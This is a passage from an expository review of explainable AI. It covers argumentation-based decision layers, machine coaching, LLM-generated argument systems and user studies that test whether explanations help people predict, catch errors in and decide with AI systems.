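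Meske and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be responsible when an explanation is easy to understand but imperfect. Suppose a mistyped kidney reading led the program to recommend a higher dose for the patient. An explanation based on general medical knowledge might give good reasons for a higher dose without mentioning the kidneys. The list of scores is much harder to use, but it would at least have given the nurse a reason to check the reading.

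## Checking and contesting: explanations in the form of arguments

Checking a decision layer involves several tasks, and one person rarely has the knowledge for all of them. A nurse who sees the kidney reading among the program's scores can compare it with the laboratory's record, but may not know whether a higher dose is right for patients with healthy kidneys.

### What there is to check

Suppose the layer's rule is to raise the dose if the patient has high blood pressure and healthy kidneys. Anyone who has access to the patient or the records, and who understands what "healthy kidneys" means, can check whether the patient meets both conditions without knowing anything about the program.

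Someone can also check whether the conclusion follows from the rule. This takes no medical knowledge, and a computer can do it more reliably than a person, who may misread even the "and" in a rule.

The hardest thing to check is whether the rule is good. This takes a pharmacologist or, better still, the records of many past patients, because one patient who does badly on a higher dose doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Writing the rule clearly lets an expert find it but adds no evidence for it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, twelve participants found explanations in the form of rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that the explanations gave no reasoning for the rules.

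Someone who finds a fault also needs a way to correct it. Changing a concept's value, as the birdwatcher did with "striped chest", fixes one case but leaves the rule unchanged. To dispute the rule, a person needs to state an objection in a form the system can use.

### The case for arguments

Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, propose that systems meant to work closely with people should reason by weighing arguments instead of by classical logic. In classical logic, new information never cancels a conclusion, and a single contradiction makes every statement provable. People, however, often withdraw conclusions when they learn more. In an experiment known as the suppression task, people read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. Most conclude that she will study late. When they also read that she will study late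 if the library is open, many no longer draw that conclusion, although it still follows in classical logic.

Dietz and colleagues rely mainly on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who concluded from many experiments that people reason in order to defend their positions with arguments. Michael (2019), in *Machine Coaching*, also cites Mercier's finding that people are lazy and biased when they produce arguments alone, but demanding when they judge others' arguments in a discussion. Kakas, a computer scientist at the University of Cyprus, reports in *ERCIM News* that a formal model of argumentation fits people's answers in the suppression task and two other classic reasoning tests.

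This is good evidence that people exchange reasons and accept exceptions, but weaker evidence for any particular formal system, because a model can predict people's answers without being easy for them to read.

Allowing exceptions also suits rules that a program has learned from limited data. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, imagine a bag from which every bean so far has been white. A black bean refutes "all beans from this bag are white" as a strict rule, but the program can keep the rule as an argument that a stronger argument may defeat. If small beans turn out to be black, the argument that a small bean is black defeats the general one because it is more specific. If wrinkled beans turn out to be green, there are two arguments about the color of a small wrinkled bean, and neither defeats the other. Kakas and Michael suggest that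 the program could then present both arguments and let a person decide.

### Attack, defeat and priority

Suppose a phone assistant has three rules: block calls at work, allow calls about family emergencies, and always allow calls from my manager. A rule and the facts that trigger it make up an argument. Michael defines one argument as attacking another if the first argument's conclusion contradicts a step in the second, unless the rule behind that step has priority over the first argument's final rule.

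If the manager calls during working hours, one argument supports blocking the call and another supports allowing it. Without priorities, each attacks the other and the assistant accepts neither. If the user gives the manager rule priority, only the argument for allowing the call can still attack, so it defeats the argument for blocking it.

| Call during working hours | Argument for blocking | Argument for allowing | Result |
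|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown number | At work | None | Blocked |
| Sister, calling from a hospital | At work | Family emergency, with priority | Allowed |
| Manager | At work | Manager, with priority | Allowed |
| Manager, before the user sets priorities | At work | Manager | No decision |

An attack can also target an intermediate step of an argument. Suppose the first step in the assistant's argument for blocking an unknown number is to infer from the time of day that the user is at work. On a public holiday, a stronger rule that the user isn't at work on holidays defeats this step. But if the duty roster lists the user for that day, and the roster rule is stronger still, the roster argument defeats the holiday argument and so defends the original one.

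To settle such chains, the assistant accepts every argument that nothing attacks, discards every argument that the accepted ones attack, and repeats this with the arguments that are left. Here it accepts the roster argument and discards the holiday argument in the first round. In the second round, no remaining argument attacks the time-of-day argument, so it accepts that too.

In a strict system, the user would have to rewrite the first rule as "block calls at work unless the caller is my manager or it's a family emergency", and rewrite it again for each new exception. Michael objects that such rules soon become unreadable. Priorities let the user add an exception without changing the old rule, but someone who reads only "block calls at work" will wrongly predict that the manager's calls are blocked. To predict a decision, the reader has to look for every rule that might defeat the one they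 have read, and people in Lage and colleagues' experiments were slower when the information they needed was on separate lines.

### Machine coaching

Michael's proposal, machine coaching, lets people revise a system's rules by arguing with it. In the main example, an assistant comes with general rules about working hours, meetings and sleep. One Tuesday it silences a call from the user's spouse, and the user asks why.

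The assistant finds the call and displays its argument: it was 11:30 on a weekday and the user was in a meeting, so under its rules it should not interrupt. The user replies that it may interrupt when the spouse calls. The assistant turns this counterargument into a new rule and gives it priority over the existing rules that conflict with it.

A program that learned only from the user's behaviour would need to observe several such calls, and it might learn the wrong rule. If the user was abroad and all the spouse's calls came between midnight and six, it could just as easily learn that anyone may call at night.

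Sometimes the coach supplies a missing argument instead of defeating an existing one. For example, the assistant lets the phone ring loudly one Saturday while the user is on a work trip abroad, because none of its rules implies that the user is at work. The user tells it that a work trip abroad counts as being at work, which contradicts none of its existing rules. In a later article in *ERCIM News*, Michael adds that a coach can ask for reasons even when a decision is correct. This can expose a correct decision made for the wrong reason, which ordinary training would reward.

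Giving the newest argument priority is simple, but it can change more than the coach intended. In Michael's example, the user complained only about a meeting, but the rule about the spouse overrides both the rule about meetings and the rule against calls between midnight and six. The order of the lessons also matters. If a user teaches the assistant "always allow my manager" and later tells it to block calls during illness, the manager's calls will be blocked on sick days, even if the user meant "always" to include them. A designer could reduce such surprises by showing the user which older rules a new one would override before they confirm it.

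### What the convergence guarantee covers

Michael proved that coaching can efficiently produce a set of rules to which the coach will seldom object. The proof imagines a coach with a private set of rules. For each case, the program presents the rules behind its decision, and the coach can object in four ways: by not recognising a rule, by pointing out that a rule contributes nothing, by supplying a missing rule, or by giving a counterargument that the coach's own rules can't defeat. The program starts with no rules, makes the changes that the objections call for, and stops after a long enough run of cases without any. For any small ε and δ that the designer chooses, the result satisfies

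chance that the coach objects to a new case ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The time this takes grows only polynomially as the designer asks for smaller values, or as the cases and the coach's rules get larger.

A long run of cases without objections is evidence that a set of rules rarely draws them. If the rules would draw an objection in more than 5 per cent of cases, the chance that 60 cases in a row draw none is below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. The full proof needs longer runs because the program tries many sets of rules, and any of them might draw no objections by chance.

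The guarantee holds only if the coach's rules can be arranged in a single order of priority, the coach follows the procedure every time, and the cases all come from the same distribution. A new job could change that distribution. A tired coach who lets a bad argument pass breaks the procedure, and the program treats the silence as approval.

Michael hypothesizes that people will find coaching easy because arguing comes naturally to them, and suggests testing this by measuring their mental effort. But a coach has to produce counterarguments as well as judge the assistant's arguments, and Mercier's findings suggest that people are better at judging.

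Even if every assumption holds, the method guarantees only agreement with the coach, not truth. Michael accepts that coached rules can be wrong, and that coaching replaces the bias in learned rules with bias closer to the user's own. For phone calls this is mostly what people want, since the user's preferences are the standard. But if a doctor coached a diagnostic program to follow a mistaken belief, the program would consistently produce arguments for the mistake. Michael recommends the method for areas where mistaken actions don't have critical consequences, which excludes many of the decisions that most need checking.

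### Connecting the arguments to a network

The proof also assumes that the facts of each case are beyond dispute, but in a system built on a neural network, some of those facts are the network's estimates.

In the design that Michael describes in *ERCIM News*, each output of the network corresponds to one concept in the argument layer. The output enters the layer as an argument, which the layer accepts unless a stronger one defeats it. For example, a network might classify a call as an emergency because of shouting at the start. A rule that calls from a football stadium aren't emergencies could defeat that argument. Michael compares accepting the network's output immediately to fast, intuitive thinking, and searching for arguments against it to slow deliberation.

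The decision layer can also provide training labels for the network. Kakas and Michael do this with abduction, which means reasoning from a result to something that would explain it. If the user confirms that the assistant was right to allow a brother's call at work, and only the emergency rule could have allowed it, the layer infers that the call was an emergency. "Emergency" then becomes a training label for the network, without anyone having to supply it directly.

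The inferred label is only as reliable as the rules. If the user was just happy to talk to the brother that afternoon, the network learns to label a chat an "emergency". Michael writes that successful coaching aligns the system's intermediate concepts with the coach's. That is plausible for concepts that the layer defines through arguments, such as "at work", because the coach can question their definitions, but a concept that the network detects directly has no definition for the coach to question.

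### An experiment on arguing with a machine

In *The effect of argumentation on cognitive functions at human-machine interaction*, a master's thesis supervised by Michael at the Open University of Cyprus, Tsiraki (2022) tried to measure the mental effort involved. The analysis covered 258 people, who answered nine probability puzzles online. After each puzzle, a simulated machine showed the correct answer with a prepared explanation, and participants could change their answer.

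The participants were in three groups. The first only read the machine's explanations. The second had to explain each answer before seeing the machine's explanation, and then saw their own explanation again. The third had to explain each answer after reading the machine's explanation. To measure effort, Tsiraki played spoken letters and asked participants to press the space bar for "D" but not for "B". People under a heavier mental load should do worse at this.

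| What participants did | People | Answers changed | Puzzles answered correctly | Success with the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only read the machine's explanation | 86 | 122 of 773 | 33.1% | 26.1% |
| Explained their answer before reading it | 89 | 0 of 801 | 37.7% | 25.8% |
| Explained their answer after reading it | 83 | 0 of 747 | 34.0% | 28.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the letter task. This doesn't show that arguing is effortless, because the letters played while participants rated their confidence, not while they wrote their arguments. Many participants also ignored the letters altogether. Tsiraki acknowledges both problems.

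People who had to explain an answer never changed it afterward, in any of 1,548 cases. Of these answers, 992 were wrong, even though the machine had just shown the correct ones. Tsiraki describes the lack of changes as greater consistency and concludes that arguing also reduces bias. But having to defend an answer may have made people cling to it, which would be a problem for a method that depends on people and machines correcting each other. A rate of exactly zero is also so extreme that changes may not have been recorded correctly.

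Tsiraki also reports that arguing improved the performance of people with the most relevant training, such as mathematicians and economists (p = 0.022). Going by the counts in the thesis, the three groups included only 10, 10 and 15 such people, and Tsiraki analysed each person's nine answers as if they came from different people. Participants also chose each answer before explaining it and never changed it afterwards, so any benefit from arguing must have come from expecting to have to explain themselves or from something they had learned on earlier puzzles.

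The experiment is only indirectly about coaching, because the machine had no rules that participants could revise. Nobody therefore experienced the main benefit of coaching, which is a system that behaves better next time.

Kakas describes a pilot experiment in which participants answered questions about everyday if-then statements, then saw the answers and explanations of COGNICA, a program that reasons by argumentation. When they had disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer about half the time. Kakas gives no figure for people who saw only the program's answers, so something other than the explanations may have persuaded them.

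### Convincing people and explaining a decision

An argument can change someone's mind without explaining anything. *Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) illustrates the difference with a piece of nibbled cheese. The cheese is an argument that there is a mouse in the kitchen, because it gives us a reason to believe something we weren't sure of. The mouse explains why the cheese is nibbled, but it isn't an argument that the cheese is nibbled, since we can already see that.

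A decision layer could persuade the user with an argument that played no part in its decision. Suppose the phone assistant blocks a call because it misread the user's calendar, then displays the message that most calls from unknown numbers are fraudulent. This is a good argument for blocking the call and might satisfy the user, but it had nothing to do with the decision. An argument layer that makes the decision itself avoids this fault, because the arguments it accepts are the ones that produced the result. But some argument layers only imitate a learned model. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) lists this "approximated" kind among the ways of combining the two fields. As with any layer that imitates a model, its arguments can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

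Hahn and Tešić also distinguish what convinces people from what should convince a rational person. Michael's theory aims for explanations that a particular user finds convincing. That goal is reasonable for a personal assistant, but it would be dangerous for a system that can be wrong about matters of fact, because people should trust such a system only as much as its record justifies.

An argument's structure doesn't show how good the argument is. Hahn and Tešić give an example: strawberry ice cream is more popular than pistachio partly because people prefer the colour. This has a claim and a reason, like any sensible argument, but a diagram of its parts wouldn't show whether the reason is good. Likewise, attacks and priorities determine which argument wins only after someone has decided which rules are stronger.

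Hahn and Tešić prefer to use probability theory to judge how far a reason should change a person's belief, given how reliable its source is. In the phone example, under the rule "always allow my manager", the number on the screen counts as proof of who is calling. If criminals often fake that number, the argument should count for less, however high its priority. Coaches are unreliable sources too. Hahn and Tešić cite research showing that people struggle to explain how everyday things they use competently work, and find their own explanations more convincing than they should. A coach's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a new rule is right.

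### Argument layers over language models

Recent systems use a language model to write the arguments and a formula to weigh them. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a website where a user enters a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". The language model writes arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those arguments, and gives each a base score between 0 and 1. The user can change the scores or add arguments, and the program recalculates its confidence in the claim.

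The standard formula first combines the arguments on each side. If a claim's supporters have strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, their combined strength is

s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

The attackers' combined strength, a, comes from the same calculation. If the claim's base score is b, its final strength is

b − b(a − s) if the attackers are stronger, and b + (1 − b)(s − a) otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that a patient should have radiotherapy, with a base score of 0.5. One supporting argument has a strength of 0.6, and two attacking arguments have strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. The attacking arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the support, so the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. A doctor who knows that the stronger attacking argument is out of date can set its strength to zero. The combined attack then falls to 0.5 and the claim's score rises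 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the recommendation changes from against treatment to in favour.

Anyone can verify the arithmetic that produces the recommendation. The base scores are harder to check, because a language model supplies them without showing where they came from. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) prompts a model for a single percentage to rate both how well an argument supports the claim and whether the argument is true. A low score could therefore mean that the argument is false, or that it is true but irrelevant. Contesting the score would require different knowledge in each case.

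ArgLLM-App limits its diagrams to two levels of arguments below the claim, to avoid overloading users. But the claim and each first-level argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so the largest diagram has 8 + 64 = 72 arguments besides the claim. Dejl and colleagues report no trial with users.

Corrections in ArgLLM-App affect only the claim at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system designed to carry corrections over to later cases. It uses a language model to extract general arguments about treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from four clinical guidelines. Each argument has a condition. One objection applies only if the tumour involves a brain area essential for functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday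 functioning. For a new patient, the language model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes arguments whose conditions aren't met, and the formula scores each treatment. A doctor who corrects a shared argument changes the recommendation for every later patient to whom it applies.

Dejl and colleagues tested this on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The labels came from rules that an oncologist helped write and reviewed. They tried eight versions of ArgEval with each of two small language models.

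| Language model | Matches when asked directly | Matches with ArgEval, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% | 44.3% to 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

The best version did slightly better than asking its language model directly, but designers would have to know in advance which version to use. The scoring was also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended", so a system could match every label by giving every treatment exactly 0.5. The versions that started each treatment at 0.5 generally did better. Measuring how well the systems ranked the treatments is less open to this problem, and on that measure the best version scored 0.977, compared with 0.953 for the same language model without arguments.

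In a case study, contesting the arguments for one patient substantially improved ArgEval's performance on the other patients. A doctor's mistaken change would spread just as widely. A hospital could guard against this by testing each change on past cases before accepting it.

There is little evidence that clinicians want explanations in the form of arguments. Rago and colleagues see a crucial gap in the lack of user studies supporting argumentation's presumed benefits. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) compared three kinds of argument for a diagnosis. Users found the simplest kind, which points to the features that support the diagnosis, the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They gave lower ratings to arguments that rule out other diagnoses and to arguments about what would have changed the result. Advocates of argumentation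 count such comparisons with alternatives among its strengths. Most of the experts would not use any of the three kinds to explain a case to a colleague.

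## Measuring explanatory value: whether people understand and decide better

Ratings like these record what people think of an explanation, which is only one way to measure its value. Researchers can also count the rules in the explanation, ask people to predict what the system will do, check whether they notice the system's mistakes, or compare the decisions they make with and without the explanation.

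| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the rule set | There is little to read | Whether anyone understands it |
| Ratings by people or language models | Readers like the explanation or believe they understand it | Whether they can use it, and whether it is true |
| Predicting the output | People know what the system will do | Whether they notice when it is wrong |
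| Catching errors | People reject wrong outputs | Whether they also reject right ones |
| Deciding better | People get more cases right | Whether the explanation helped, or just the system's answer |

Counting rules is cheap because it needs no participants, but it is a rough guide, as the short but difficult program for "ancestor" showed.

Comparing decisions takes the most resources because researchers need three groups: people who work alone, people who see only the system's answer, and people who see the answer with an explanation. The difference between the last two groups' results is the explanation's contribution. The explanatory effect in the teaching experiments is a similar difference, but for people who later have to work without the system.

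### What "this makes sense" establishes

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, relied on ratings. Their policy-aware agent, a program that plans its actions under written policies, schedules hospital nurses. It adds penalty points whenever a schedule breaks a policy and looks for the schedule with the fewest points. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds three points, and understaffing a shift adds five, plus one for each missing nurse.

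To explain a decision, the program forces the opposite decision, searches for a new schedule, and reports which policies the new schedule breaks. For example, if a user asks why a nurse called Zelda has Saturday 3 February off, the program reports that making her work that day would break the policy that her first day off each week should be a Saturday.

Merhout and Inclezan showed 12 people this explanation and another about a nurse called Howard, who had not received a day shift.

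| Response | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| It makes sense | 9 | 9 |
| It makes sense after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| It doesn't make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Rated own understanding 4 or 5 out of 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Wanted more information | 3 | 5 |

Everyone thought Howard's explanation made sense, but the program had not established that it was true. According to the explanation, every possible schedule with Howard on that day shift would violate a policy, such as another nurse's preference for day shifts. But the program had stopped its search for the best schedule after five seconds, before the search was finished, and used the latest schedule it had found. It therefore couldn't rule out a schedule that violated no policies. A note warned that other schedules might violate different policies, but it didn't mention that some might violate none.

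The survey could not have revealed this problem, because its questions were only about how the explanation seemed to the reader. A harder question would have been whether Howard could have had the shift if the other nurse had no preference. The survey also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that this kind of explanation works better than another kind, or than no explanation.

### Ratings that miss a fault

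Ratings would be more useful if they fell when an explanation revealed a fault in the system. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether they do, using 59 people and a simulated program that judged from pictures whether someone near a railway track was in danger. The program explained each judgement by showing five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar. If the person was as close to the track in all five as in the original, the program had presumably used distance, and if the distances varied, it had presumably ignored it.

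A good program should use distance and ignore the scenery. If all five pictures have the same background, viewers should worry that the program may fail in other settings. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises this concern. They then rated how well the program had done its job, from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Average rating when all five pictures matched | Average rating when they varied |
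|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly gave higher ratings when the program kept the relevant features, but they did not rate it lower for keeping the background. Only five of the 59 people rated it at least five points higher when the backgrounds varied, while 14 had the opposite preference.

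People may still be able to recognise the fault. Müller and Klausing asked for a general rating, not for a list of features the program shouldn't use, and all the pictures came from one railway testing site, so the changes in background may have been easy to overlook. But a designer who relied on such ratings would not have learned that the program's assessment of danger depended partly on the background.

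### Language models as judges

Language models can rate thousands of explanations in the time it takes to recruit a few people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues used them to rate explanations, then tested whether people learned anything from the highly rated ones.

The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result eliminates half of them. If p is the share of the possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from a test is

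H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If there are eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54. Participants chose only the first test for each problem and scored 1 if they picked the best available test.

A learning program found this strategy and expressed it as logical rules. Two language models described the rules in plain English, and a third combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three language models acting as judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and detail. They scored these explanations higher than the handwritten templates from the earlier experiments on the Island Game and merge sort.

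High scores did not guarantee that an explanation was correct. For one part of the strategy, Ai and colleagues rejected high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit. They checked the top-scoring quarter by hand and chose correct ones for the trial.

The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded six who were very slow. Of the remaining 144, 40 practised without explanations, 62 received the generated ones, and 42 received short ones written by an expert. Everyone practised on circuits, but the test also included two problems with the same underlying structure: finding a clog in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

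The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), even though feedback during practice gave both groups with explanations extra help by highlighting relevant parts of the circuit.

Ai and colleagues also looked at just the 56 people who did better on their first problem. On circuits, people given the expert's explanations outperformed both those given none (p = 0.046) and those given the generated ones (p = 0.038). The generated explanations again made no significant difference (p = 0.75). This analysis was exploratory, and one problem is a noisy way to sort people by ability. Ai and colleagues also divided people by reading time, which gave them more chances to find a difference.

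One suggestion is that the generated explanations were too complex for the task. The expert's explanations were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test, while the judges were instructed to reward depth and detail. This is plausible, but the generated and expert explanations differed in more than length. The judges were also models from early 2025. Newer models may be better at recognising useful explanations, but researchers would still have to compare their scores with what people learn.

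### Predicting what the system will do

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured understanding in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by asking 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions. The AI sorted wavy lines into class A or class B. A peak in one short stretch of the line meant A, and a valley there meant B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band over the stretch that mattered.

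Baer and colleagues moved this band to cover all of the important stretch or only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the important stretch covered | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
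| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Less faithful explanations made prediction harder, but many people struggled even with a perfectly faithful one. With the band in exactly the right place, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, and many of the others did little better than guessing. The band showed people where to look, but they had to work out the rule themselves. A decision layer that stated the rule in words might have helped more, though the experiment didn't test one.

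People can predict correctly without knowing the rule. Of the 23 people who predicted correctly, 12 named the right pattern, nine described a different one and two described none. Some may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe the pattern.

People's ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. When the band covered 70 or 55 per cent of the important stretch, nobody correctly predicted more than 15 of the 20 decisions. Yet 40 and 37 per cent of those groups, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent of the group with the accurate band. Ratings rose with the ability to predict only in the accurate-band group, where the relation was weak to moderate.

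### A clear model whose mistakes were harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a system also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of features. One group saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another saw a version with eight. Half of each group could see the weights.

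In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. The versions of the model made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the model looked.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best (p < 0.001), but they did not follow it significantly more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to follow it.

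One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake.

A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

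weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among participants who got no warning, those who could see the model's weights again corrected it less than those who couldn't. With the warning, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Distraction is still only a good guess, because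 nobody measured where people were looking.

Showing more of the model could also make it harder to predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model than people who saw none. They also made the largest errors in their own price estimates. These comparisons were not planned in advance, but both experiments showed the same pattern.

The weighted sum in these experiments was a deciding layer with only two features, about as simple as a layer can be. It was completely faithful and people could predict its output, yet displaying it made a serious mistake harder to correct. The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to doctors or engineers. Still, the remedies are easy enough to try. A system can ask for the user's own judgement first, or warn the user about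 unusual cases.

People may also use explanations less when an AI system is wrong, which is when they need them most. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a study in which people assessed claims with an AI system's help. Participants rated having explanations as more helpful than having none, but they reported using them more often when the system was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent).

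### Concept bottleneck models with real users

In the apartment experiments, people could overrule the model's price but couldn't change what went into it. A concept bottleneck model lets them do both. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* with 12 dermatology specialists and trainees, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and with 104 people who played blackjack. Concepts increased people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

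Agreeing with a model does not necessarily mean deciding well. The skin model was right on seven of the ten photographs, so a specialist who always agreed with it would have made three mistakes. Furby and colleagues found that trust in the models was sometimes misplaced. Five of the 12 specialists never changed a concept, and neither did 29 of the 52 players who had the option. Each blackjack group had only 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

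Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran two much larger experiments for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), with 705 participants in the final analysis. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a bird was a Savannah sparrow or a Le Conte's sparrow. Each person classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

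Participants received one of four levels of support. The first group worked alone, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw six concepts, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click on a concept to change it and see whether the label changed. The email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a warm-coloured chest.

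| Support | Emails: accuracy | Birds: accuracy | Birds: accuracy when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On emails, people with any of the three kinds of support did better than people working alone, but concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy beyond the label. On birds, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone. These groups did not do significantly better than people given only the label, which weakens the evidence that the concepts themselves helped.

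### Whether concepts help people catch errors

The groups differed in how they handled the model's mistakes, which the overall figures do not show. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its label were right 55 per cent of the time, while people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time (p = 0.047, after correction for multiple comparisons). The 68 per cent is about what people scored on the same emails without help, so the fixed concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by a wrong label. People who could change the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label.

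The bird results look different. Since the model was right on eight items in ten, a group's overall accuracy is

accuracy = 0.8a + 0.2c

where a is its accuracy when the model was right and c its accuracy when the model was wrong. For people working alone, 0.73 = 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2c, so c is about 69 per cent. The same calculation gives about 55 per cent for people with the label and 50 per cent for people with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift each figure by up to five points. People who could change the concepts were right on 60 per cent of the model's mistakes. None of the differences between groups on these items was significant.

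For birds, there is no good evidence that concepts helped people catch the model's errors. The gain over working alone came from people with support accepting more of the model's correct answers. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would see similar small gains on emails and birds, and might wrongly assume that concepts helped people catch errors in both.

The bird experiment may slightly understate the benefit of support. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 participants, most of them for failing attention checks, and 130 of those who failed had worked alone. The people left in that group were probably more careful than average.

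### Who changed the concepts, and what it achieved

In the email task, people changed 22 per cent of the concept values the model had got wrong and 9 per cent of those it had got right. In the bird task, where the features were easier to see, they changed 33 and 5 per cent. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so in either task.

Changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy on emails. On birds, people were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 per cent when they changed none (p < 0.001). People may have paid more attention to the birds whose concepts they changed, which would explain part of this difference.

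When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, accuracy in the interactive bird group rose from 83 to 86 per cent, making it significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But this compares the more active members of one group with everyone in another. Bogani and colleagues reply that the exclusion did not improve the email results by a comparable amount. Yet in their supplementary analysis, the odds of a correct answer, relative to working alone, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds. These increases are similar enough that motivation could explain much of both.

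They also attribute the rise to 86 per cent mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, but most of the gain came from accepting its correct answers. Accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent on the birds the model got wrong and from 89 to 91 per cent on those it got right, which were four times as numerous. Over ten birds, the first improvement adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 correct answers and the second adds 8 × 0.02 = 0.16.

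Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups with support in either task, whether or not they used the concepts. However, people who changed concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only labels did. The model did outperform unaided people, getting 80 per cent of the items right compared with their 73 to 76 per cent. Seeing the model misidentify a striped chest may have made its conclusions seem less reliable than they were. On birds, people who could change the concepts were also more confident in their own answers than people working alone.

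### When concepts are likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to improve decisions when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people are willing to interact with them. These hypotheses are reasonable, but two tasks aren't enough to separate them, because the birds were less familiar than the emails and also had clearer concepts. Two of the researchers, labelling the concepts independently, agreed on 90 per cent of the labels for birds and 74 per cent for emails. The only significant evidence that concepts helped people catch errors came from emails, the familiar task with the vaguer concepts.

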